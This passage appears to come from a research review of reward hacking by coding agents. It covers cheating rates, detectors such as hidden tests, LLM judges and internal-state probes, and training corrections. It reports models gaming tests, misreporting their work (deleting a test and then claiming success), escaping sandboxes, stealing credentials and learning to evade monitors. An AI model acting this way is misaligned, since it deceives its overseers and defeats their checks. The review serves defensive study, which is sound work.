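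Gui also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and found no cheating. Only one search matched a suspicious pattern, and it was a reasonable step in fixing a build problem. Gui infers that Anthropic has fixed the cheating reported in earlier Claude models. But Jain's auditor found retrieval in most of the same model's successful attempts on its Max setting. The two tests used different tasks, tools and definitions, and the model could reach the answers only in Jain's. Good behaviour in a sealed environment therefore doesn't show how a model will behave in an open one.

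### Training on flawed tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers tested what happens when training rewards cheating on a large scale. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. They consider the result a plausible picture of what real training could produce if a developer made little effort to prevent hacking.

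The model, called Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat on its training tasks and then cheated on other tasks with a grader. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it left its sandbox, stole login credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, evade safety monitoring and give dangerous advice about biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack.

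Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in evaluations that had no clear grader or no way to earn a high score by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task.

The comparison with the earlier version shows that the training changed the model's behaviour, but fully separating the effect of the flaws from the effect of more reinforcement learning would take a matching run on sound environments. Because Anthropic deliberately chose flawed environments, the experiment can't show how often normal training has this effect. It also measured misconduct, not code quality. It is relevant to coding assistants mainly because a model that learns to cheat on one set of tests can also cheat on tests that a developer has repaired, as Gui suspects happened in the sealed environment.

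### Sessions with real users

Cheating seems much rarer in everyday work, where there are usually no hidden tests to beat. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used language-model judges to examine 8,600 coding sessions for Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. One judge looked for *overselling*, where the agent gives a misleading account of its success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The other judge looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission.

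Zhang's headline figure of about 2% for severe cases of each behaviour applies only to SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, where 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe evasion of monitoring. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. Pooling the two sources gives roughly 1% for each. The sources had different users, projects and models, so it's hard to say why the rates differed.

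The behaviour counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product. These rates exclude milder cases and faults the agent didn't know about, and an honest agent can still write code that is hard to maintain.

### Why no single frequency follows

The rates in the table range from 0.1% to 90% (Gui's 18 of 20 tasks), but they measure different things.

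| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate | Out of | Situation of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen team | Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | Attempts at three benchmarks | Tested after training without a monitor |
| Qwen team | Looked for a fix outside the project | 7.03% | Attempts at training tasks | In training |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Public gain without a private gain | 73.8% | KernelBench optimizations | Searching |
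| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Public gain without a private gain | 46.8% | ALE-Bench optimizations | Searching |
| *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* | Reward hacking | 32% to 55% | KernelBench tasks, by version of the agent | Searching |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible results minus hidden results | 43 to 48 points | Tests passed by Claude Code | Searching |
| Jain | Retrieved the fix | 63% | Successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro | Being tested |
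| METR, cited by Rogero | Tried to hack the reward | About 80% | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at early MirrorCode tasks | Being tested |
| Gui | At least one of eight models looked for the answer | 18 of 20 | Tasks in a sealed environment | Being tested |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 1.8% | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | In use |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 0.1% | 3,627 Transluce sessions | In use |

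A rate can change considerably depending on whether it is calculated over all attempts or only passing ones. In the Qwen run, the monitor flagged 38% of all attempts but 42% of passing ones. Jain's 63% covers only passing attempts. On the same benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, 38% of Qwen-Turbo's passing attempts were flagged, and these flagged passes made up 21% of all its attempts.

Rates also depend on which tasks the researchers chose. Gui picked tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, while most of Zhang's sessions were probably routine work. A developer who wants to know how often an assistant cheats on difficult repairs would learn little from an average over all sessions.

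More capable models don't consistently cheat more or less. Rogero's survey notes that Cursor found more retrieval in stronger models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, whose tasks contain tests that contradict the instructions, found more cheating in stronger models, except for Claude models. *SpecBench* found a smaller gap in stronger models, partly because its gap includes ordinary programming failures, which stronger models avoid more often. A model can get better at both honest work and cheating, and how often it cheats then depends on which is easier on a given task.

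None of these figures is the share of training runs in which the gap widens. Estimating that would require many runs, including uneventful ones, with an independent measure of quality at several checkpoints in each. Researchers have more reason to publish a run that went wrong than one whose reward caused no trouble. The Qwen team, for example, described how static judges led policies to write ever longer web pages. Runs without such problems are sometimes published too, such as Chambon and colleagues' long run with a fixed reward for fast code.

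## Can the divergence be detected?

The reward alone can't show whether a policy is writing better code or has found a shortcut, so developers need other evidence. They can check for bad code with hidden tests or expert review. They can also check for cheating by examining the trajectory that led to the code or the model's internal states as it writes.

### Hidden tests

The simplest check is to keep some tests out of the reward and compare the pass rates on the rewarded and held-out tests, as *SpecBench* does. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide data on how well this exposes cheating. They told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs for contest problems and make the visible tests pass "by any means necessary". Each problem also had 12 hidden tests.

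When the model couldn't edit the visible tests, 16,490 of its programs passed them by recognizing the test inputs or storing the answers. All but 150 of these programs, or 99%, failed the hidden tests. But 8,354 programs that didn't cheat also passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. A developer who treated every such program as cheating would be wrong about one time in three, and more often in normal work, where models cheat less.

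Confusing honest failures with cheating doesn't affect measurements of quality, since both groups of programs are wrong, but it makes the cause harder to find. Honest failures point to tests that cover too little, while cheating may point to an insecure environment.

Held-out tests can't expose a shortcut that produces correct code, such as copying the original fix. They also provide little information about attempts that never passed the visible tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found hacks among such attempts, so studies that examine only fully passing code may undercount hacks. On problems with clear instructions, it found no hack that passed every held-out test, apart from programs based on heuristics. It suggests using held-out tests as an inexpensive filter before paying for a language-model judge.

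Passing a test that is impossible without cheating is stronger evidence of cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could read files left over from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. One test case was accidentally impossible to solve, but the agents that had copied the answers passed it. Such a test should produce almost no false alarms, but it catches only agents that cheat on that case.

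### Expert review of a fixed sample

Experts can judge qualities that hidden tests leave out. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends regularly comparing a proxy score with expert judgement and tracking their correlation as well as the mean score. The developer chooses a fixed set of tasks, has the current model attempt them, and asks experts to rate the results without seeing the scores. The developer then repeats this procedure on the same tasks with later versions of the model. The statistic is chosen in advance so nobody can pick whichever one looks best.

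Suppose the mean score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 between two checkpoints, while the correlation between the scores and the experts' ratings falls from 0.6 to 0.2. In a straight-line fit, the share of the variation in ratings that the scores account for is the square of the correlation, so it has fallen from 36% to 4%. The scores are now little help in picking the better patch, even though the higher mean suggests progress. If the same is true among attempts at a single task, GRPO will mostly reinforce differences that have little to do with quality.

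The correlation doesn't show whether the code got worse, so the developer also has to compare the experts' mean ratings. It can't reveal a constant overstatement either, because a score that is always too high by the same amount still has a correlation of 1 with quality. Tracking the correlation is therefore better for finding a growing gap between score and quality than a constant one.

The correlation can also fall when the score is as accurate as before. If a better policy writes patches of more even quality, the differences in quality shrink while the noise in the score stays the same. In the example, the correlation would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 if the spread of quality shrank to about a quarter of what it was. Rescoring the old patches would avoid this problem, but a fixed verifier would give them the same scores as before, so this check could never detect a divergence.

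Sample size also limits what can be detected. With 50 rated patches at each checkpoint, a fall in correlation from 0.6 to 0.2 is unlikely to be chance. A measured fall from 0.6 to 0.5 could easily be chance unless each checkpoint has at least about 370 rated patches, more than METR's four maintainers reviewed in their whole study.

If a score rises while its correlation with quality weakens, Jarmak advises developers to stop relying on it for acceptance decisions and to find the cause before changing any threshold. The policy may have found a loophole, the experts may have changed their standards, or the data may be incomplete. The fixed tasks can also become outdated, in which case the developer has to start a new series.

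This advice comes more from the theory of overoptimization than from experience with coding assistants. Jarmak's own evaluation framework includes a similar check, but it has never run on live data. The check compares scores with whether merged changes survive for 30 days and withholds headline results if the correlation is too low.

### What actions reveal

Trajectories provide evidence about every attempt without waiting for experts. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* records the agent's commands, network access, version control use and edits, then compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request's page. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of trajectories and adds recurring new shortcuts to the list. It prioritizes attempts that passed or were flagged, so a new shortcut that keeps failing could stay off the list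 for some time.

The Qwen team's review of training attempts shows why a monitor has to examine actions as well as results. Overall, 59.99% of attempts passed. The table's last column, calculated from the other two, shows how common each behaviour was among passing attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Pass rate | Share of passing attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved a ready-made solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | 5.2% |
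| Looked for a fix outside the project | 7.03% | 61.69% | 7.2% |
| Searched the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | 19.9% |
| Tailored the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | 8.3% |
| Overfitted to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | 25.8% |
| Tampered with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% | 2.9% |
| Tampered with the program that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% | 5.7% |

Knowing that an attempt passed barely helps identify which of these behaviours it involved. The chance of retrieval rises only from 4.3% to 5.2%, and the chance of overfitting to visible tests falls from 30% to 26%.

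### Judges that compare several attempts

A language model can look for anything suspicious, including shortcuts that aren't on a monitor's fixed list of patterns. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether such judges do better when they can compare several trajectories. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 trajectories, 249 of them clean. A Claude model wrote the trajectories, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The judges saw one, five or ten trajectories at a time.

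GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45% when it saw one trajectory and 63% when it could compare several. These are macro F1 scores, although the paper's text describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 for hacks and the F1 for clean trajectories. On this benchmark, a judge that flagged nothing would score about 33% and one that tossed a coin about 50%, so 45% is very poor and 63% is moderately good.

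Comparison probably helps because the judge can see what normal work looks like. The judges were also better at naming the type of hack when 90% of the group was clean than when 25% was. Detection could therefore get harder late in a training run, when hacking has spread and a group contains few clean attempts for comparison. But the attempts in a GRPO group are all at the same task, which should make them easier to compare than TRACE's separately written trajectories.

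The judges were good at recognizing changes to tests but much worse at recognizing hacks when this required understanding the task's purpose, as with the use of leaked information. They also often wrongly called a trajectory clean because the user in it had accepted the work or the agent had openly admitted a flaw.

Some hacks leave too little evidence in the trajectory for a judge to detect them. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the agent's trajectory and the result for 40 attempts, and asked whether each was a hack. The model was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance, though the sample is small. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest attempts. *BenchShield* concludes that a judge also needs records the agent can't see, such as the grader's source code, which shows whether a suspicious action could have affected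 the reward.

### Detection at low cost

Running a large model on every trajectory takes a lot of compute. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) instead uses a network with only 14 million parameters, trained on a laptop. The network turns each trajectory into a list of 128 numbers, so that trajectories with similar outcomes get similar lists. A simple classifier uses the list to estimate the probability of a hack. The data came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of command-line tasks in which researchers had told some of the agents to cheat.

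Researchers often report a detector's accuracy as *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt. The small network's AUC was 0.947, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest attempts, it caught 83% of hacks. On a smaller set of 442 trajectories, which left out agents that had been told to cheat and didn't, it caught 91%, compared with 71% for a GPT-5.4 judge. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the network costs roughly a millionth of a dollar per trajectory, compared with about a cent for the judge.

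Most of this accuracy depended on what the agents wrote about their work. When the researchers removed this text and left only the commands and their output, AUC fell to 0.62 and the network caught 8.5% of hacks. A new network trained without the text had an AUC of 0.76 but still caught only 23%. Large models used as judges depended on the text too, but less. In Terminal-Wrench's own results, they caught 62% of hacks with the text and 44% without it.

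The high scores may also reflect how Terminal-Wrench prepared the data. Terminal-Wrench used a language model to remove explicit references to hacking from the hacking agents' messages, but the descriptions of the honest trajectories mention no such rewriting. The network may therefore have learned partly to recognize rewritten text. Belenky and colleagues tested it on a further rewrite of 30 hacks it had caught, and it still caught 23. Its accuracy could still be quite different on agents that cheat without being told to.

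### What internal states reveal

If a policy cheats without writing about it, the shortcut might still be detectable in its internal computations. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 173,561 trajectories from their contest problems. The model could edit the tests as well as its solution in one version of the task, while the tests were read-only in the other.

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its *internal state*. HackTrace, the detector that Jiang and colleagues built, uses these states, which the model has to calculate anyway. One version gives token i the score

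uᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

where hᵢ is the normalized state from two of the model's layers, and w and b are learned from labelled trajectories. It then averages the eight highest scores. A line that special-cases a test can thus produce a high result even if hundreds of ordinary tokens surround it.

The choice of training labels had a large effect on how well detectors worked. Jiang and colleagues labeled a trajectory as a hack either whenever the final files contained a shortcut, or only when the shortcut also worked, meaning that the code passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The table shows how well several detectors recognized shortcut attempts after training on each kind of label, for tasks with editable tests. The AUCs compare attempts at the same problem, so a detector can't score well just by recognizing which problems are easy to exploit.

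| Detector | AUC, trained on attempts | AUC, trained on successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HackTrace, eight highest token scores | 0.981 | 0.650 |
| HackTrace, averaged and final states | 0.962 | 0.303 |
| States after asking the model whether it was truthful | 0.990 | 0.149 |
| 22 features of the final files | 0.991 | 0.246 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually gave honest attempts higher scores than shortcuts. This happened because few of the shortcuts had worked. The training data for editable tests contained 11,003 attempts at a shortcut but only 294 successes, so labelling only the successes as shortcuts marked 97% of the attempts as clean. A detector trained on those labels learned to treat test tampering as a sign of a clean attempt. With read-only tests, where most shortcuts worked, the choice of label made much less difference.

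Labelling all attempted shortcuts, including failed ones, is also more useful for warning developers early. If a policy tries to special-case the tests and makes a mistake, the attempt earns no reward, but a later one may succeed and be reinforced. A detector that recognizes only successful shortcuts can't give a warning until training has started to reward them.

The most accurate version that needed no extra pass through the model combined internal states with features of the final files. It had an AUC of 0.997 over both kinds of task, and it caught 99% of shortcuts while flagging 1% of honest attempts. The 22 file features alone reached 0.985, so internal states added a little accuracy on shortcuts that were already fairly visible in the code. Internal states are also available before the model finishes writing. Halfway through the model's last turn, the version in the table's first row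 had an AUC of 0.917.

These results come mainly from one small model on short problems, and a language model supplied most of the labels. The labels also depend on the final files, so a correct patch copied from the internet would count as clean. This part of the method requires access to a model's internal states, which most customers of commercial assistants don't have.

### How often a flag is right

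A detector's accuracy doesn't by itself determine how often its flags are right, because that also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. If h is the share of attempts that are hacks, the share of flags that are right is

0.9h / (0.9h + 0.05(1 − h))

The table applies this to 10,000 attempts. The lower rate is close to the 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling, and the higher rate is close to the share of attempts flagged in the unmonitored Qwen run.

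| Share of hacks | Hacks caught | Honest attempts flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 38% | 3,420 | 310 | 92% |

If only 2% of attempts were hacks, the same monitor would flag 6.7% of attempts, and nearly three in four of those flags would be wrong. A developer who punished every flagged attempt would mostly be punishing honest work, and one who used the share of flagged attempts to estimate the rate of hacking would overestimate it.

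The monitor could still reveal a widening gap. If hacking rose from 2% to 38% during a run, the flag rate would rise from 6.7% to 37.3%, which is too large a change to be noise. If hacking rose from 1% to 2%, the flag rate would rise only from 5.9% to 6.7%, and a check of 500 attempts couldn't reliably detect the difference.

When hacks are rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of flags more than catching the last few hacks does. At HackTrace's reported 99% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, two in three flags would be right if 2% of attempts were hacks. Jiang and colleagues also tested a low rate of hacking by removing the permission to cheat from the prompt for read-only tests, after which only 37 of 4,000 attempts contained a shortcut. The token-scoring version caught 27 of them and flagged roughly four honest attempts, so most of its flags were right, although it missed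 10 shortcuts.

A second monitor could check the flagged attempts. If 2% of attempts were hacks, and the second monitor were as accurate as the first but made independent mistakes, 87% of the attempts flagged by both would be hacks. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The three best judges in the study by Deshpande and colleagues agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, although even the best was often wrong, so they must have shared many of their errors. A better second check would use different evidence, such as hidden tests or human review.

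People can check a flag faster if the monitor points to the suspicious action. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a benchmark called HackBench that tests this ability. It numbers every command in real agent trajectories, and the monitor has to identify which ones were part of a hack.

### Honest code that passes and is still poor

A perfect detector of cheating would still let through honest code that is bad. In the read-only runs, 8,354 honest programs, about a third of those that passed the visible tests, failed the hidden ones, and HackTrace is trained to treat them as clean. Deshpande and colleagues found a related problem when judges mistook deliberately degenerate code for an ordinary engineering deficiency.

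Hidden tests can catch code that behaves wrongly, but not working code that will be hard to change. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's incomplete use of `LOG_WARNING` in FrontierCode didn't change the program's output, so no test of that output could catch it, and there was no cheating for a monitor to find.

Experts can find such faults, but only in the patches they read, and their verdicts are inconsistent, as METR's study of maintainers showed. If a policy's code slowly becomes harder to maintain while remaining honest and correct, a small sample of verdicts may not show the decline for many checkpoints.

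## Can the divergence be corrected, and does the correction last?

The simplest way to correct a shortcut that a monitor has caught is to stop rewarding it. Among the eight attempts at the leap-year bug, the three honest repairs and the special-casing patch each had an advantage of +1. If the developer sets the patch's reward to 0, the mean reward falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.48. Each honest repair then gets an advantage of about +1.29, and the other five attempts, including the patch, each get about −0.77.

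That treats the shortcut the same as an honest failure. To discourage it more strongly, a developer can make its reward negative. At −1, the special-casing patch has an advantage of −1.89, compared with −0.38 for the four failures and +1.13 for the honest repairs. The negative reward matters most on hard bugs, where the shortcut may be the only attempt that passes. If its reward were 0, all eight rewards would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from them. A reward of −1 gives the shortcut an advantage of −2.65, compared with +2.65 without a monitor.

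A larger penalty also makes the monitor's mistakes more harmful. If the monitor catches the special-casing patch but also wrongly flags one honest repair, and both get a reward of 0, that repair's advantage drops from +1.29 to −0.58. If both get −1 instead, its advantage drops to −1.41 while the four failing attempts have an advantage of 0, so training treats a good repair as worse than code that doesn't work.

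Another option is *screening*, which discards flagged attempts before calculating the advantages. With the special-casing patch discarded, the three honest repairs each get an advantage of +1.15 and the four failures each get −0.87. If the monitor flags an honest repair by mistake, screening loses that example but doesn't train the model against it.

### Penalties and screening compared

*Steering RL Training*, an open benchmark of corrections, compares the two methods. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 992 programming problems in an environment with a deliberate flaw that let the model's code replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named this function but didn't mention the flaw. Before training, the model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, 79% of its answers to new problems passed only because they had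 replaced this function.

The researchers then repeated the training with different corrections, three times each, and graded the results with the original tests. They trained a baseline model without the flaw. Their first monitor was perfect because it used the original tests to identify every hack. With this monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than the baseline, which surprised the researchers.

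Even with a perfect monitor, cheating slowly increased in some of the screened runs. The monitor flagged only answers that failed the original tests, so a correct answer that also replaced the tests kept its full reward. The policy therefore kept replacing tests. Jiang and colleagues found the same problem when they trained detectors only on successful shortcuts.

In most runs with less accurate monitors, cheating either nearly disappeared or reached 40% to 60% of answers. It exceeded 20% in four of the 15 screened runs and one of the 15 penalized runs. The researchers conclude that penalties suppress cheating better, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The evidence that penalized models solve fewer new problems is a little stronger. When monitors were equally accurate, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more of these problems than penalized models, with a margin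 of error of about 2 points.

A monitor's overall accuracy didn't predict whether it would prevent cheating. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalties based on it gave some protection. By contrast, one of the three runs with a penalty from a 90% accurate monitor ended in widespread cheating. However, because of the judge's false alarms, models trained with it learned much less about programming than those trained with better monitors. A developer choosing a monitor therefore needs to know what share of hacks it catches and what share of honest attempts it flags.

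Results also varied so much between runs that a researcher who had trained only once with each correction could have ranked the corrections in almost any order.

### How large a penalty has to be

The run with the 90% accurate monitor failed because the penalty was too small. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for the correct format. A flagged hack lost 3 points, which left it with the same 0.5 as an ordinary wrong answer. But the monitor missed one hack in ten, so the average hack earned

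0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This was better than honest failure, and most honest attempts failed. To remove the advantage, the penalty has to be larger than the reward for passing divided by the share of hacks caught, here 3 / 0.9, or about 3.33. The researchers suggest 4, which would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but warn that a larger penalty would hurt honest answers flagged by mistake more.

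Jiang and colleagues tested different penalty sizes when they used their detector, HackTrace, in training. The reward for each attempt was

R − λ × ψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it doesn't, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a shortcut that passes still earns at least 0.5 even when the detector is certain, while an honest failure earns 0 or less. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model for 120 steps and tested it on 60 new problems at regular intervals. The table shows the results for one set of training problems, with 16 runs for each penalty.

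| Penalty strength (λ) | Cheating, as a share of passing programs | Honest passes, as a share of all attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

Across all settings tested, strong penalties (λ of 2 or 10) cut the cheating share from 82–91% to 1–5%. The small penalty barely reduced it, although the detector was just as accurate at the start.

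The same language model that labelled HackTrace's training data also classified passing programs as honest or not. If it missed some kind of shortcut, the detector probably learned to miss it too, and programs using that shortcut would be counted as honest. The hidden tests provide more independent evidence. Programs that were classified as honest and passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% of attempts without a penalty to 16–17% with one.

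Meanwhile, the table's figures imply that the pass rate on the visible tests fell from about 45% with no penalty to about 28% at the highest penalty. A developer who compared the two models only by that rate would have picked the one with no penalty, which mostly cheated.

### The monitored Qwen run

The same thing happened in a larger experiment, the monitored run in *The Verification Horizon*. The Qwen team penalized the tokens of any Qwen-Turbo trajectory that matched a high-risk pattern on the monitor's list. For each pattern, the list gave the evidence to look for, the leak it might reveal and how to respond. The reviewing agent kept adding patterns during training.

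On average across three benchmarks, passes with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% of attempts without the monitor to 0.56% with it. Clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The first two columns of figures below combine clean and flagged passes.

| Benchmark | All passes, unmonitored | All passes, monitored | Clean passes, unmonitored | Clean passes, monitored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
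| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 61.1% | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The monitored model passed the tests less often on every benchmark. But if the flags are right, it wrote nearly all of its passing fixes itself, while the other model looked up a large share of its fixes.

It is hard to tell whether the flags are right, because the same monitor supplied the penalty and counted the shortcuts afterwards. If the policy had learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, the monitor would count those passes as clean. The Qwen team's account of the experiment includes no independent check. A good one would be to retest both models in sealed environments, as Jain did with Claude Opus 4.8. If the monitored model had learned to fix bugs by itself, its score would barely change.

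The improvement is still too large to dismiss. The monitored model would be no better than the unmonitored one only if about a third of its clean passes involved undetected shortcuts, even assuming that the unmonitored model's involved none. That seems unlikely, though not impossible, given that a reviewer was looking for new shortcuts. The result also comes from just one monitored run and one unmonitored run, and the benchmark of corrections shows how much repeated runs can differ.

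### A prompt that asks for the shortcut

*Inoculation* changes the instructions and keeps the rewards the same. The developer adds a standing prompt during training that tells the policy to exploit any loophole it finds, and removes it afterwards. The special-casing patch still gets its +1, but the policy is now following instructions when it writes the patch. It may therefore learn to take shortcuts only when told to, instead of whenever it can.

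In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave only partial protection, and the amount varied widely between runs. After the prompt was removed, some models cheated little, while others cheated almost every time. The most protective prompt caused the largest loss of programming ability. It also described the flaw in detail, which a developer can't do for a flaw nobody has found yet.

Anthropic researchers have had more success with inoculation, but for a different purpose. According to the benchmark's account of their work, inoculation stopped a larger model's cheating from spreading into broader misconduct. The researchers didn't measure how often the model still cheated on code or how well it programmed, so the two results don't conflict.

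### Limits on how far the policy can move

All of these methods except inoculation need a monitor that recognizes the shortcut. A limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point doesn't, and many training methods already include one. In the form that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey of reward hacking, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where KL is the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the limit. The best policy under this formula multiplies the reference model's probability of writing each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A large β keeps these factors close to 1, so the policy hardly changes.

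The earlier example of a rare trick that fools a reward model shows what the limit can do. Suppose the good half of the reference model's attempts score 1, the one attempt in 1,000 that contains the trick scores 3, and the other bad attempts score 0.

| β | Good code | Trick | Other bad code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
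| 0.2 | 2% | 98% | 0% |

Training with a moderate limit gives better code than no training, but with a weak limit the policy mostly uses the trick. β is hard to choose because the policy's score in the table keeps rising as β falls. A developer would need an independent measure of quality to see that 0.5 was better than 0.2.

Some researchers prefer to limit the *chi-squared divergence*, which rises much faster than KL divergence when a policy concentrates on something the reference model almost never wrote. It is the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. Moving from the reference model to 98% good code gives a KL divergence of about 0.6 and a chi-squared divergence of about 0.9. Moving to 98% tricks gives about 6.7 for KL and 960 for chi-squared. The divergence for tricks is therefore 11 times as large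 as for good code under KL, but about 1,000 times as large under chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues, who define hacking by comparison with a reference policy, recommend the chi-squared limit.

Both limits apply to anything rare, including good code. If the reference model fixes a hard bug once in 1,000 attempts, a limit strict enough to block the trick will also prevent the policy from learning that fix.

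Limits also do little about a shortcut that earns the same reward as honest work. Special-casing the leap-year tests and repairing the rule both score 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and there is still one special-casing patch for every three honest repairs at any β. In practice, training can produce a higher share of cheating than that. In Jiang and colleagues' runs without a monitor, 91.3% of passing programs cheated with β at 0.0001 and 85.1% with β at 0.1. If β has its usual meaning in GRPO, a limit 1,000 times stronger reduced cheating only slightly.

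### Several scores at once

A second score can correct the first if the two are wrong about different code. Suppose a rubric judge gives the honest leap-year repairs 0.8, the special-casing patch 0.1 and the four failures 0.5. Averaging these scores with the test results gives 0.9, 0.55 and 0.25. The special-casing patch still scores slightly above the group's mean, with an advantage of +0.06. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, the patch gets 0.1 and its advantage falls to −0.56.

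An average lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. Chambon and colleagues found this problem when they averaged speed and correctness, and Fan and colleagues found it when they rewarded good reasoning in programs that failed. Requiring a good result on both measures avoids the problem, but a false negative on either one blocks good code. Neither method catches a flaw that both measures miss.

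Developers can also update the verifier during training, as the Qwen team did with its list of patterns. That experiment doesn't show how much the updates contributed, because it compared the updated monitor only with no monitor. A third run with a fixed list would have shown whether new patterns were necessary.

### Asking the agent to review its own work

When an agent improves a program by repeated edits, there is no training signal to change, but the developer can change the prompts. Zhao and colleagues studied self-improving code agents and tested a method called *retrospection*. At certain points, the agent's model reviewed its past edits and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, its criticism was added to later prompts. The agent was still trying to raise the same public score.

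The table shows how often the public score improved without any private improvement, averaged over three models.

| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, after 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, after 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, after 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

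Retrospection seemed to help on KernelBench in two of the four settings, but it isn't obvious why reviewing 15% of steps should work when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't. Reviewing every new best score gave the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. The study used only 10 ALE-Bench tasks, and their results varied a lot between trials, so some of the increase there may be noise. Either way, a developer couldn't rely on retrospection without testing it on their own task.

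The weakness of putting criticism in the prompt is probably that the agent still keeps whichever version has the highest public score. The criticism may make a shortcut less likely, but if the agent finds one anyway, the search selects it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports a fall in cheating that was larger than most of these effects, but it was unintended. Its cause is unknown, so developers can't yet reproduce it.

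### Training against a monitor

The main objection to using a monitor in training is that a policy can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by cheating in a way the monitor doesn't recognize. Both raise the reward equally and lower the number of flags, so the monitor becomes another proxy score that the policy can exploit, as it can the tests.

Jiang and colleagues observed this with a simple detector based on the words in the submitted files. When they started using it as a penalty, it separated shortcuts from legitimate programs with an AUC of 0.96 on the policy's own passing attempts. By step 240, its AUC had fallen to 0.14, far worse than chance. Cheating had returned to 46% of passing attempts, and the detector missed nearly all of it.

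*Steering RL Training* contains weaker evidence that a policy can learn to evade its monitor. In runs that ended in widespread cheating, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. In the other runs, it fell slightly or improved. There were too few runs to rule out chance, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the policy had learned to evade the monitor. They also cite experiments by Gupta and Jenner and by OpenAI in which models did learn to evade monitors, including monitors that read the models' internal states.

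Other monitors remained effective. With HackTrace as a strong penalty, cheating still made up only 0.8% of passing programs between steps 260 and 360. With a weaker penalty (λ = 1), that share fell from 29.8% in the first 120 steps to 0.0% in the six runs that Jiang and colleagues continued. A detector based on 22 features of the final files also kept working for 240 steps, with an AUC of 0.98 and a cheating share of 1.2%. In the benchmark of corrections, a penalty based on internal states prevented cheating in all three runs.

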